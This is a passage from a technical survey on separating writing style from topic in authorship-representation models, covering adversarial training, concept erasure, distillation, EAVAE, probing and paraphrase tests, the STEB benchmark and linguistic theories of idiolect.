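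Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely authors takes log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97 bits. If each author writes about one of ten equally common topics, every topic has 100 authors, and H(Y|T) is log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 bits. The vector can hold at most 6.64 of the 9.97 bits, or 67%. This share is the overlap measure α from the Bible experiment, with topic in place of the passage.

The effect on accuracy is harsher than 67% suggests. Naming the author also names the topic here, because each author has only one, and z is no help in choosing among the ten topics. Nobody can therefore name the right author from z alone more than one time in ten, however distinctive the writing. The ceiling rises when authors divide their texts equally among more of the ten topics:

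| Topics per author | Authors per topic | Most that z can hold about the author | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.64 bits | 10% |
| 2 | 200 | 7.64 bits | 20% |
| 5 | 500 | 8.97 bits | 50% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 100% |

If all the candidates write about the same subject, removing topic need not make them harder to tell apart, since 6.64 bits are enough to pick one author out of 100. If they write about different subjects, some of the lost information is the topic shortcut, which would be useless once the authors changed subject. But the vector also loses information about any stylistic habit that differs between the groups. If film reviewers as a group use more semicolons than cooks, semicolons reveal something about the topic, so an encoder that is strictly independent of topic cannot fully record their use, even though our film reviewer would still use them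 in a recipe.

### Independence within each author's texts

A weaker requirement is that z be independent of topic given the author, so that I(z;T|Y) = 0. The vectors for our reviewer's film reviews and recipes would then have the same distribution, while different authors could still have different distributions. In principle, this need not lose any information about the author, since a vector that encoded only the author's identity would satisfy the requirement and keep all 9.97 bits.

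This requirement also has no effect when each author writes about only one topic. I(z;T|Y) can't exceed H(T|Y), the uncertainty about the topic once the author is known, which is 0 in this case. Every encoder then meets the requirement, including one that encodes only the topic, so a penalty for violating it would stay at 0 throughout training.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the choice between the two requirements depends on how the data were generated. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant if its output would stay the same when only an irrelevant feature of the text changed. The altered text is never observed, so they derived the patterns that an invariant predictor must show in observed data. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review, the prediction must be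 independent of the irrelevant feature given the label. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a hidden common cause links the label to the feature, the prediction must be unconditionally independent of the feature.

Authorship belongs to the first kind, because the author produces the text. In the diagrams of Veitch and colleagues, the link between label and irrelevant feature comes from a shared cause or from how the data were selected, whereas authors choose their subjects. The same condition still follows, as long as an author's habits don't vary with the subject. But this condition has no effect when each author has a single topic.

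Their experiments suggest that the choice of penalty matters. In one, they altered the words "the" and "a" in some Amazon clothing reviews, for instance to "thexxxxx", so that the alteration was correlated with the review's score. They fine-tuned BERT to predict the scores, then switched the alteration on or off and counted how often the prediction changed. With a penalty for dependence given the score, the best model changed its prediction for 1.4% of reviews. With a penalty for unconditional dependence, the best figure was 2.8%, and reaching that level of stability greatly reduced accuracy. In a second experiment, the model predicted whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, and the irrelevant feature was the review's sentiment. Here the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. Both tasks had only two labels and two values of the irrelevant feature, far fewer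 than thousands of authors and topics.

The penalty that fits authorship compares the model's outputs for an author's texts on one topic with its outputs for the same author's texts on another, so it cannot use authors who write on only one topic. The theorem on when an invariant predictor is also the safest choice under changing correlations has a different condition, called overlap, which requires every topic to occur with at least two authors. The collection of 1,000 authors meets this condition, with 100 authors per topic, but the penalty still cannot be applied because each author writes on only one topic. A usable collection therefore needs both topics shared by several authors and authors who write on several topics. Even then, matching outputs across an author's topics is necessary for invariance but does not prove it.

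### Training against a topic classifier

The most common penalty is an adversary, a second classifier that learns to predict the topic from the vector while the encoder learns to make it fail. A device called gradient reversal, introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), lets a program train both at once. One training step goes like this:

1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into vectors, and the program calculates the usual authorship loss from them.
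2. The vectors also pass through the reversal layer, which leaves them unchanged, to the adversary. The adversary predicts each text's topic, and the program calculates its loss.
3. The program works backwards from both losses to find how each weight should change. The adversary's own weights move in the direction that improves its predictions.
4. When the correction from the adversary reaches the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by −λ. Below this point, the encoder's weights move in the direction that makes the topic harder to predict.

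*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) defines the gradient reversal layer with two equations that no function can satisfy together, R(x) = x in the forward pass and dR/dx = −I in the backward pass, where I is the identity matrix. The encoder therefore minimises the author loss minus λ times the topic loss.

The setting λ determines whether training strengthens or weakens features that reveal both author and topic. Suppose that raising one of the encoder's weights would lower the author loss at a rate of 0.5 and the topic loss at a rate of 2. Ordinary training would raise the weight. With the reversal layer, the net benefit of raising it is 0.5 − 2λ. The weight still rises at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 1 it falls, and the encoder loses some information about the author along with the topic.

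If no possible adversary can predict topic from an encoder's vector better than chance, the vector is independent of topic, and the information limit applies in full. Giving the adversary the author's name as well weakens the requirement to independence from topic among texts by the same author. But if each author has only one topic, the adversary can infer the topic from the name, whatever the encoder does. The adversarial encoder that Bischoff and colleagues trained on fan fiction had this problem, so it needed some examples with the usual pairing of author and fandom reversed.

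### What a defeated adversary leaves behind

The vector z can still contain information about the topic T when the adversary does no better than guessing. The adversary's average loss, measured in bits, can never be lower than H(T|z), the uncertainty about the topic that remains once z is known. H(T) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on I(z;T), the amount of information z contains about the topic. When the adversary is guessing, that bound is 0, which is compatible with any amount of remaining topic information.

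Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much information about an attribute can remain after adversarial training. They trained small neural encoders on tweets for two tasks, classifying sentiment and detecting whether a tweet mentioned another user, with an adversary that predicted the writer's race, gender or age. A program had predicted the race labels from location and wording, and these labels in effect separated African-American from Standard American English. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the attribute from the vectors. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

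| Main task | Attribute | Encoder trained without adversary | Encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions another user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions another user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In the first row, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% when training ended, while the fresh classifier reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The adversary still reduced the leak by more than half for race in the sentiment task, but by only about a sixth for gender.

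Strengthening the adversary helped a little, but unpredictably, and no setting worked best throughout. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and up to ten adversaries at once. Using five brought the first figure down from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using ten prevented the encoder from learning its main task at all, as did λ = 5 on the sentiment task.

Their unbalanced version of the data is closer to the authorship problem because the attribute and the label were correlated, with one group writing most of the tweets in one sentiment class. Without an adversary, the fresh classifier scored 73.5% for race. One adversary reduced this to 60.6% and five reduced it to 58.6%, but enlarging the single adversary raised the score to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

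The cause of the gap is not fully clear. It may arise partly because the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, whereas a fresh classifier works on fixed vectors. But restarting the adversary from random weights every few passes did not help. Memorising the training tweets does not explain the gap either, because a leak of similar or larger size appeared in the training data itself. Elazar and Goldberg found that the tweets fresh classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which the classifiers disagreed, and they suspect that rare words receive too few corrections during training. If so, topic would be harder to remove than the attributes they tested, because words that reveal a topic are mostly rare.

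The experiment used a small recurrent network from 2018 and attributes with only two values, so its percentages won't carry over to a modern encoder with a thousand topics. But an adversary's low score during training is still no evidence that the information it targets is gone, because the score is only a lower limit on how much remains.

### Learning from a softened teacher

In their 2022 work on Amazon reviews, Reddit and fan fiction, Sawatphol and colleagues used distillation instead of an adversary. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another model's outputs rather than from labels.

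They first train an ordinary authorship encoder, the teacher, and freeze it. For each text i in a batch, the teacher's similarities give a probability that each other text j is the match:

p(i,j) = exp(gᵢ·gⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(gᵢ·gₖ/τ)

Here gᵢ is the teacher's vector for text i, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the other texts in the batch. Next, they calculate the same probabilities from TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words that occur in few texts. This stands in for topic. The average TF-IDF probability of the batch's same-author pairs is the topic bias B, which is high when shared vocabulary alone is enough to find the right match. The new encoder then learns to reproduce a softened version of the teacher's probabilities:

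S(i,j) = p(i,j)^(1−B) / Σₖ p(i,k)^(1−B)

Suppose the teacher assigns 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to three texts. These targets stay the same when B = 0, but become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10 when B = 0.5, and 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22 when B = 0.8. The new encoder therefore learns to be less confident on batches that are easier for a model that matches vocabulary.

Raising the probabilities to the power 1 − B has the same effect as raising the teacher's temperature from τ to τ/(1−B), so the order of the three texts never changes. If the teacher ranked a text by a different author first because of its topic, the new encoder learns to rank it first too, but with a lower probability. B is also a single number for the whole batch, so it softens a match based on punctuation as much as one based on topic. The method does not guarantee any limit on how much topic information remains in the vector.

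The table gives Recall@8 for encoders trained with two losses, a contrastive loss and an author classification loss, in which the encoder is trained to identify the training authors. "Softened" marks the encoders trained from the softened teacher.

| Loss | Collection | New topics, original | New topics, softened | Familiar topics, original | Familiar topics, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Amazon | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.935 | 0.922 |
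| Contrastive | Reddit | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.292 |
| Contrastive | Fan fiction | 0.333 | 0.310 | – | – |
| Author classification | Amazon | 0.720 | 0.731 | 0.918 | 0.900 |
| Author classification | Reddit | 0.167 | 0.182 | 0.253 | 0.247 |
| Author classification | Fan fiction | 0.080 | 0.204 | – | – |

Softening improved scores on new topics in four of the six cases and lowered them on familiar topics in all six, by up to two points. One would expect this pattern from weakening a topic shortcut, but the effect is small. For the contrastive encoder on Amazon reviews, the gap between familiar and new topics shrank from 0.236 to 0.196. The biggest gain was on fan fiction, for an encoder that had almost failed without softening. Even with softening, it did worse than a plain word count, at 0.300.

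Softening made the contrastive encoder worse on Reddit and fan fiction, where it had started as the better of the two. Sawatphol and colleagues attribute this to topic leakage. Their Amazon training data covered four topics, while Reddit had 4,849 and fan fiction 1,200, so related topics, such as "Captain America" and "Doctor Strange", could easily end up on opposite sides of a random split. This is plausible, but softening could equally have removed some of the style information the encoder had learned.

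### Giving topic words less weight

Another approach corrects for topic in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word contributes to the vector. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2023) call their version topic-debiasing in *TDRLM*. According to Wang, the model reweights each token by how strongly it is associated with the topics in a learned dictionary, which reduces the influence of topic words without deleting them.

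A simple version of the idea would multiply each word's weight by one minus its topic score and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If "thieves" and "but" start with equal weight and have topic scores of 0.9 and 0, "thieves" ends up with a tenth of the weight of "but". The model keeps a faint signal of the author's choice of "thieves" over "crooks", which masking would delete, but it also keeps a faint signal of the topic. Also, in an encoder like BERT, each token's vector contains information from the words around it, so the vector for "but" in a story about a burglary is partly about burglary. Lowering the weight of "thieves" doesn't remove that information, and the mechanism doesn't guarantee what the final vector contains.

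Wang describes an earlier system from the same line of work that trained a topic representation and a word-choice representation together to try to separate them. Its results still varied between formal and informal text, and its designers expected it to perform worse on short texts.

A loss can also reward style directly. Wang describes a 2024 method by Terreau and colleagues that trains a document's vector to predict 300 predefined measures, including function-word frequencies, punctuation and readability. Individual numbers in the vector then correlate with named features, which makes them easier to interpret but trades off against accuracy. This constraint ensures that the vector encodes style, but not that it excludes topic, since a vector can predict both comma frequency and subject.

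### Erasing topic from finished vectors

A calculation on a trained encoder's vectors can also remove topic information. This requires topic labels for a sample of texts but no further training of the encoder, and it offers an exact but limited guarantee.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works in rounds. It trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, to predict the topic. If w is the classifier's list of weights, the method then removes that direction from every vector:

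z′ = z − w (w·z) / (w·w)

For example, the two-output encoder from the beginning mapped the reviewer's action review to (4, 3), the reviewer's recipe to (0, 3) and a stranger's action review to (4, 0). If the topic classifier uses only the first output, w is (1, 0), and the projection changes the three vectors to (0, 3), (0, 3) and (0, 0). The reviewer's two texts now have the same vector, and the stranger's has a different one. In a real encoder, a second classifier can usually still predict topic from what remains, though less accurately, so the method repeats the projection until no linear classifier does better than guessing. It often removes more directions than it needs to.

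LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does the job in one step. It calculates which part of the vectors varies together with the topic labels and subtracts it, in the way that changes the vectors least on average. Afterwards, every topic has the same mean vector μ. This is enough to defeat any linear classifier that uses a standard loss. If the classifier outputs Wz + b and its loss L is convex, as cross-entropy is, then

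E[L(Wz + b, T)] ≥ E[L(W·E[z|T] + b, T)] = E[L(Wμ + b, T)]

The inequality holds by Jensen's inequality, since a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that makes the same prediction for every text, so no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the vector.

Equal means have a consequence for systems that compare vectors. The average dot product between random texts on two topics is the dot product of the two topic means. Once all the means are equal, two random texts on the same topic are on average no more similar than two on different topics. (Rescaling the vectors afterwards, as cosine similarity does, can upset this slightly.)

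The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that after erasure the action reviews sit at −2 and 2 on a line and the recipes at −1 and 1. Both means are 0, so the guarantee holds, but squaring the values separates the topics perfectly. Even a cut at 1.5 sorts three of the four texts correctly, because the guarantee concerns loss, not accuracy. The guarantee also covers only the texts and topics used in the calculation, so texts on a new subject may be as easy to recognise by topic as before.

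Exact erasure can remove more of the representation when topic labels are fine-grained. The differences between ten topic means span at most nine directions, so erasing them takes little from a 768-dimensional vector. The differences between 1,000 topic means can span all 768 dimensions, and erasing them would then give every text the same vector. When each author writes on only one topic, erasure also removes the average difference in style between the topic groups, as the information limit implies.

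*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies linear erasure to a related problem, comparing documents by content. Removing information about a document's source or language from embeddings substantially reduced the bias it caused in similarity scores and took very little computation. An authorship researcher might prefer to keep the kind of information erased here, and the result leaves open how much of an author's style would survive the removal of topic.

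### Separate encoders for style and content

A model can represent topic separately instead of removing it from a single vector. The Explainable Authorship Variational Autoencoder (EAVAE) of Man and colleagues has one encoder for style and another for content, and it is trained in two stages.

The first stage is ordinary contrastive pretraining on 27.4 million texts by 1.3 million authors from 16 sources, including Reddit, product and book reviews, recipes and news. Man and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, with a batch size of 512, a temperature of 0.02 and hard negatives from a BM25 search. They state that they kept only authors with 10 to 1,000 texts, but their counts come to about two texts per author for the news and book collections. Authors with so few texts offer little variety of topic.

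The second stage uses 132,000 pairs of texts by 12,000 authors, made up of the hard positives and hard negatives that Man and colleagues selected with their 1,000 topic clusters. A larger language model, QwQ-32B, wrote an explanation for each pair of why the texts do or don't share an author, and of why they do or don't share their content. The model then trains like this:

1. The style encoder from the first stage turns a text into a style vector, z_s. A general-purpose embedding model, trained to match texts by meaning, produces a content vector, z_c. Each encoder actually outputs an average and a spread, and the program draws the vector at random from that range.
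2. A generator, also built on Qwen2-1.5B, receives both vectors and has to reproduce the original text.
3. The same generator acts as the discriminator. Given the style vectors of two texts, it has to write whether they have the same author and explain why. Given two content vectors, it does the same for content.

The loss adds up these tasks:

L = −log p(text | z_s, z_c) + 0.1 KL_s + 0.1 KL_c + 0.5 L_dis

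L_dis = −log p(o_s | z_s, z_s′) − log p(o_c | z_c, z_c′)

The first term is small when the generator rebuilds the text well. KL_s and KL_c grow as the distribution of each vector departs from a standard normal distribution, so in effect they penalize storing information in the vectors. In L_dis, o_s is the correct answer about the authors followed by its explanation, and o_c is the same for content.

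On HRS, where recruited authors write in five genres, the full model averaged an MRR of 47.3 and a Recall@8 of 72.2, both out of 100, compared with 29.2 and 41.8 for LUAR. Pretraining alone reached 41.2 and 52.7, so about two-thirds of the MRR gain over LUAR came from a larger pretrained model, more data and hard negatives, before the model had a content encoder. The second stage accounts for most of the Recall@8 gain. It raised Recall@8 by 19.5 points but MRR by only 6.1, so most of the newly found matches must have ranked below first place.

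| Version | MRR | Recall@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pretraining only | 41.2 | 52.7 |
| Second stage with one shared encoder | 44.5 | 58.3 |
| Separate encoders, no discriminator | 45.4 | 66.0 |
| Separate encoders, discriminator gives labels without explanations | 45.5 | 65.4 |
| Full model, but with learned vectors instead of written prompts | 43.3 | 66.1 |
| Full model | 47.3 | 72.2 |

Separate encoders make the biggest difference: merging them lowers Recall@8 by 13.9 points. The gains elsewhere were smaller. On Amazon reviews, EAVAE reached an MRR of 97.0, against 94.0 for pretraining alone and 93.4 for LUAR. On fan fiction, it barely passed LUAR on MRR (61.0 against 60.1) and had the same Recall@8.

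### Does the loss penalise topic in the style vector?

Man and colleagues present the model as disentangled by design, because it treats the two vectors as independent:

q(z_s, z_c | text) = q(z_s | text) q(z_c | text)

The equation means only that, for a given text, the random draw for one vector doesn't affect the draw for the other. Both vectors can still depend on the text in the same way. If both encoders just recorded the topic, the equation would hold exactly, and both vectors would encode the same topic for every text in the collection.

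They also describe the discriminator's training as adversarial, but the formula contains no reversed sign. The encoders and the discriminator all minimize the same loss, which is lower when the style vectors make the author easy to judge and the content vectors make the content easy to judge. No term trains a model to predict content from the style vector and penalizes the encoder when the prediction succeeds, as gradient reversal would.

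EAVAE's loss indirectly discourages storing the topic in the style vector. It penalizes every bit stored there, so repeating topic information that the content vector already supplies adds to the penalty without giving the generator anything new. This resembles paraphrase inversion, where a frozen meaning encoder leaves the style encoder with little reason to store content. But EAVAE also trains its content encoder, and the loss would be just as low if some of the content moved from the content vector to the style vector.

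The hard negatives discourage encoding topic more directly, but combining them with hard positives may have the opposite effect. If the second stage uses only these two kinds of pair, two texts have the same author exactly when their topics differ. The discriminator receives both style vectors at once, so it could label every pair correctly by checking whether the topics differ, the same reversed rule that Agarwal and colleagues found in their reranker. The loss would then train the style encoder to keep topic information.

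The ablations suggest that neither the labels on the pairs nor a penalty accounts for most of the gain. The version without a discriminator never uses the labels, yet it achieves 13.3 points of the 19.5-point gain in Recall@8. Adding a discriminator that predicts only the labels makes almost no difference (65.4 against 66.0). The remaining gain appears only when the discriminator must also produce the written explanations, which probably force the style vector to carry more detail. Man and colleagues report only single averages, so the smaller differences could be noise.

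The explanations sometimes mix style with topic. In a published example, the discriminator correctly attributes two recipe reviews to one person. Its explanation includes the phrase "make this again", which may well be a habit of the writer. But it also lists reviewing recipes with personal modifications as a shared stylistic feature, which would fit many people on a recipe site.

Man and colleagues measured how well EAVAE finds authors, and a better score on HRS could come from capturing more style as easily as from capturing less topic. Two experiments would separate these possibilities. One would continue the ordinary contrastive training on the same 132,000 pairs, without the content encoder or generator, to see how much of the improvement comes from the pairs alone. The other would train a new classifier to predict the 1,000 topic clusters from the style vector, once before the second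 stage and once after.

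## Checking what a trained representation encodes and deciding how much topic to keep

Researchers can check what a trained encoder such as EAVAE has learned by training a simple classifier on its vectors, altering the texts to see how the scores change, or using test items in which style and content point to different answers.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
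| Train a classifier on frozen vectors | Whether a property such as topic is readable from the vector | Whether that property affects which texts the encoder places close together |
| Mask or paraphrase the texts | Whether scores depend on something the alteration removed | Which of the removed things mattered |
| Set style against content | Which of the two affects distances more on those items | How well the encoder recognises real authors |

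### Reading topic and style from frozen vectors

Probing means training a classifier on frozen vectors. The researcher turns texts into vectors, trains a linear model to predict some property of each text from its vector, and scores the model on new texts. If the property is topic, the new texts should also come from new authors. Otherwise, if each author writes about only one subject, the probe could recognise an author's style and infer the topic from it.

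If a probe can recover information from a vector, the vector contains that information. For example, the probe that Liu and colleagues used on their Bible classifiers could still match passages by content when training had rewarded the use of content. A failed linear probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a nonlinear model might still recover it.

A probe's success also doesn't show that the encoder uses the information the probe finds. For example, in the scholarly-paper experiment, Kulumba and colleagues tested the models that averaged word vectors or compared texts word by word, as well as one that matched pairs of neighbouring words and E5, a general-purpose encoder with no authorship training.

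The table gives Recall@20 for each model. The other columns give the R² of a linear probe predicting three stylistic measures. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Comparison method | Recall@20 | Average word length | Frequency of "we" | Frequency of full stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.121 | 0.575 | 0.499 | 0.493 |
| Word by word | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.468 |
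| Pairs of words | 0.497 | 0.579 | 0.505 | 0.502 |
| E5 (average) | 0.167 | 0.576 | 0.493 | 0.479 |

Changing the comparison method raised Recall@20 from 0.121 to 0.497, but the probes recovered the stylistic measures about equally well from all four models, so the probes alone would not have revealed this difference. E5 even beat the averaging model, which had been trained on authorship.

The probes used the average of a text's word vectors in every model, including those that compare words individually, so the results don't prove that the encoders learned the same things. They do show that the availability of these simple measures doesn't explain the difference in retrieval.

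Kulumba and colleagues also built a test in which topic favours the wrong answer. In each of the 48 items, the anchor and the right answer were papers by the same group of authors in different fields, and the wrong answer came from the anchor's field. The averaging model got six items wrong and the word-by-word model got two wrong. On 50 items without the change of field, they got five and one wrong, respectively. Changing field therefore did little harm, though the items came from only ten groups of authors.

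Changing a model's internal vectors and observing the effect on its answers can show whether the model uses a feature, which a probe can't. Kulumba and colleagues ran the wrong author's text through each encoder and swapped in the right text's vectors at one layer. The averaging model recovered the right ranking from about layer 10 and the word-by-word model from layer 16. These numbers need caution because replacing all of a layer's vectors should reproduce the right text's score exactly at any layer, so the actual procedure must have differed from this description.

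### What masking and paraphrase showed in 2023

Wang and colleagues made an early systematic attempt to test whether authorship encoders learn style. They used LUAR's design, trained separate encoders on Reddit, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, and tested each on all three. Each query and candidate consisted of 16 comments, reviews or paragraphs by one author.

The masking experiment hid either all nouns, or all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, during training, but left the test texts unmasked. The heavier mask removed nearly half of all words and punctuation marks. The lighter mask changed MRR very little, and even the heavier one lowered it only modestly. The encoder trained on fan fiction did better on all three collections when nouns were hidden during training. Hiding only proper nouns worked better still on Reddit and fan fiction, probably because about 35% of the nouns in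 fan fiction are names.

This shows that an encoder can learn to recognise authors with little access to content words. But each mask meant training a new encoder, so the success of the masked encoders doesn't show that the encoder trained on ordinary text ignored content. That encoder may have relied on content because it was available.

Paraphrasing the queries tests the original encoder directly. Wang and colleagues used an automatic paraphraser to rewrite every query one sentence at a time, then kept the eight texts in each group that best preserved the original meaning. They compared their encoder with SentenceBERT, which encodes meaning. The table gives the MRR.

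| Collection | Authorship encoder, original | Authorship encoder, paraphrased | SentenceBERT, original | SentenceBERT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |

Paraphrasing reduced the authorship encoder's score by about 90% on Reddit and Amazon, much more than it reduced SentenceBERT's. The encoder kept 43% of its score on fan fiction, perhaps because paraphrasing preserved the characters and plots.

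A third experiment tested whether the authorship encoder could group texts by style or by topic without further training. SentenceBERT was better at telling whether financial news articles shared a topic, while the authorship encoder was better at telling whether passages shared a broad style, such as Shakespeare, tweets or song lyrics. Wang and colleagues point out that these styles also differ in subject, which should have helped SentenceBERT.

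Wang and colleagues concluded that the encoder's success came largely from sensitivity to style. The evidence supports this and rules out the possibility that such encoders learn only topic. However, an encoder can be sensitive to style and still rely heavily on topic, and Wang and colleagues expected their encoders to carry some topical information.

Their comparison of training sets is easier to misread. They paraphrased Reddit queries for encoders trained on different numbers of authors:

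| Training authors | MRR, original | MRR, paraphrased | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 | 0.188 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 90% |
| About 1 million | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.237 | 90% |
| About 5 million | 0.293 | 0.032 | 0.261 | 89% |

The loss grew with the number of authors, but the share lost hardly changed. The larger encoders lost more mainly because they performed better to begin with. Wang and colleagues took the growing loss as a sign that better encoders are more sensitive to style, but these numbers give no evidence that the encoders' balance of style and topic differed.

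The size of the loss, whether large or small, also doesn't measure how much an encoder relies on topic. Paraphrasing can remove content along with style, and SentenceBERT's 58% loss on Amazon suggests that paraphrasing removed something useful for matching subjects. An encoder that recognises our film reviewer by the word "stunt" would also do worse if the paraphraser wrote "trick". Paraphrased text may also be unlike anything in the encoder's training, and only the queries were paraphrased, so they no longer resembled the candidates. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a query kept its meaning and how far its results fell, which counts against lost content as the main cause. However, they had already discarded the worst paraphrases, so the range of quality was narrow.

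Running a topic-only baseline on the original and paraphrased queries would help separate the effect of losing style from the effect of losing topic information. If the baseline's score stays about the same and the encoder's falls, the encoder probably depended on style. If both fall, the paraphrases changed too much to tell whether it did.

### What STEB's two overall scores measure

STEB, a benchmark that Rivera Soto and colleagues released in June 2026, combines probes and forced choices with practical tests. Its 96 datasets in seven languages cover five kinds of task: grouping texts by style, judging pairs, searching for an author, ordering sentences by style, and probing. The researchers tested 40 models and gave each two overall scores, using only the English datasets.

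The operational score reflects the tests that the field has built. To avoid counting near-duplicates several times, Rivera Soto and colleagues grouped datasets that rank the models alike and averaged within each group first. The definitional score starts from a definition of style instead. It gives equal weight to three things:

- how well a model recovers the style of genres, registers, periods, demographic groups, dialects and individual authors
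- how well it represents linguistic features
- content independence, its accuracy on ordering tasks that include a misleading text with the same content

The table gives results out of 100 for seven models. "Author search" is MRR and the two verification columns are AUC.

| Model | Operational | Definitional | Author search | Easy verification | Hard verification | Content independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
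| LUAR-CRUD | 50.8 | 43.6 | 77.6 | 86.6 | 61.2 | 10.6 |
| STAR | 50.8 | 44.9 | 67.0 | 88.4 | 58.3 | 14.1 |
| CISR | 45.6 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 32.3 |
| StyleDistance | 49.3 | 56.1 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 62.2 | 44.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 48.7 | 45.8 | 63.2 | 77.7 | 55.9 | 18.7 |
| Jina Embeddings v3 | 40.5 | 36.8 | 47.4 | 88.8 | 44.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 35.6 | 41.0 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.5 | 29.1 |

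LUAR-CRUD, one of two versions of LUAR in the benchmark, narrowly has the highest operational score, and StyleDistance has the highest definitional score. CISR beats LUAR-CRUD on the definitional score only because it scores higher on content independence. On the other two parts of that score, LUAR-CRUD averages 60.1 and CISR 56.8.

Jina Embeddings v3, which is trained to match meaning, scored higher than LUAR-CRUD on the easy verification sets and worse than chance on the hard ones. Subject matter is therefore enough to do well on the easy sets, so LUAR-CRUD's lead over CISR on them is poor evidence that it represents style better.

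Rivera Soto and colleagues describe the hard pairs once as sharing no content and once as having more topic overlap than the easier pairs. Under either description, topic would be useless for telling same-author from different-author pairs. The second description better fits the below-chance scores of the meaning-based models.

GPT-2 XL, a language model not trained to compare texts, almost matched CISR on content independence but was poor at recognising authors. This supports Wegmann and colleagues' advice to read content-independence scores together with results on author recognition.

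StyleDistance also had an advantage because its training set included some of the benchmark's data. Without those datasets, its lead over CISR on content independence shrinks to about two points, although the overall order of the top models stays the same.

RoBERTa-base, which has no authorship training, had the best probing score in the benchmark at 61.3, while CISR, its fine-tuned version, scored 52.5. But RoBERTa-base scored only 10.3 on content independence, compared with 32.3 for CISR. Fine-tuning made CISR's distances depend less on content while making simple stylistic measures harder for the probes to recover.

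How a test handles long texts can also change which encoder scores highest. STEB cuts a long text into sections, turns each into a vector, and averages the vectors. With this method, StyleDistance ranked first of five encoders on verification in Dutch, Greek and Spanish, with an AUC of 0.724, and MSR, a multilingual encoder trained with random masking, ranked fourth with 0.694. When Rivera Soto and colleagues kept only the beginning of each text, MSR ranked first with 0.675 and StyleDistance fourth with 0.584. A researcher who plans to judge long documents should decide how to handle them before comparing encoders.

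Telling only one system to ignore topic can also distort a comparison. On a small search through Amazon reviews, LUAR-CRUD reached an MRR of 87.8, against 63.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The prompt told GPT-5.2 to disregard topic, while LUAR-CRUD could use it, so the result doesn't show which system is better at recognising style.

### Do people have a style apart from the situation?

All these checks assume that style is separate from a text's purpose. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, argues that methods based on word frequencies work because authors write in slightly different registers.

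His argument starts with a gap in the usual explanation, which is that everyone has a personal dialect. Dialect research measures how often a speaker chooses one form over another with the same meaning, such as "trunk" over "boot". Methods for recognising authors, however, usually count words such as "the" and "of" as a share of all words, and these have no obvious alternatives. Research on register does predict that such frequencies will vary. For instance, people use more past-tense verbs when telling a story and more pronouns when talking face to face.

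Grieve tested the idea on 260 opinion articles from the *Daily Telegraph* in the late 2010s, 130 each by William Hague and Charles Moore. Both men are Conservatives of similar age who studied humanities at Oxford or Cambridge. Grieve looked for the combination of 50 common function words on which the articles differed most, and separately did the same with grammatical features that linguists use to describe registers.

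Both separated the two authors, and their scores for the articles had a correlation of −0.90, which was negative only because the two scales ran in opposite directions. Moore tended to tell stories, using many past-tense verbs and words such as "he", "his" and "was". Hague tended to argue a case, using "to", "will" and "would" more often. The frequencies of function words thus reflected two ways of writing a column.

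Grieve's argument is persuasive for Hague and Moore, but they are only two writers in one genre. The analysis doesn't control for what each column was about, and Moore's fondness for stories might be a lasting personal habit. Grieve accepts that personal dialects exist and suggests that Moore's frequent use of "which" may be an example. He also says researchers still need to examine how individual authors vary between registers.

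In *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, Nini (2023) proposes that repeated use turns words, phrases and grammatical patterns into units that people produce automatically. Everyone has a different history of use, and so a different store of units. On this account, a person's idiolect, or individual variety of a language, exists in memory, and function-word counts are a rough trace of it. People who often write "the" do so because they use constructions that contain it, not because they like the word.

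According to Wang, Nini treats an idiolect as a series of grammars over time, so comparisons make sense only within a limited period. Nini also notes that researchers have tested thousands of features without finding one that stays constant for each author across time and genre. He rejects the idea that style is a layer on top of content.

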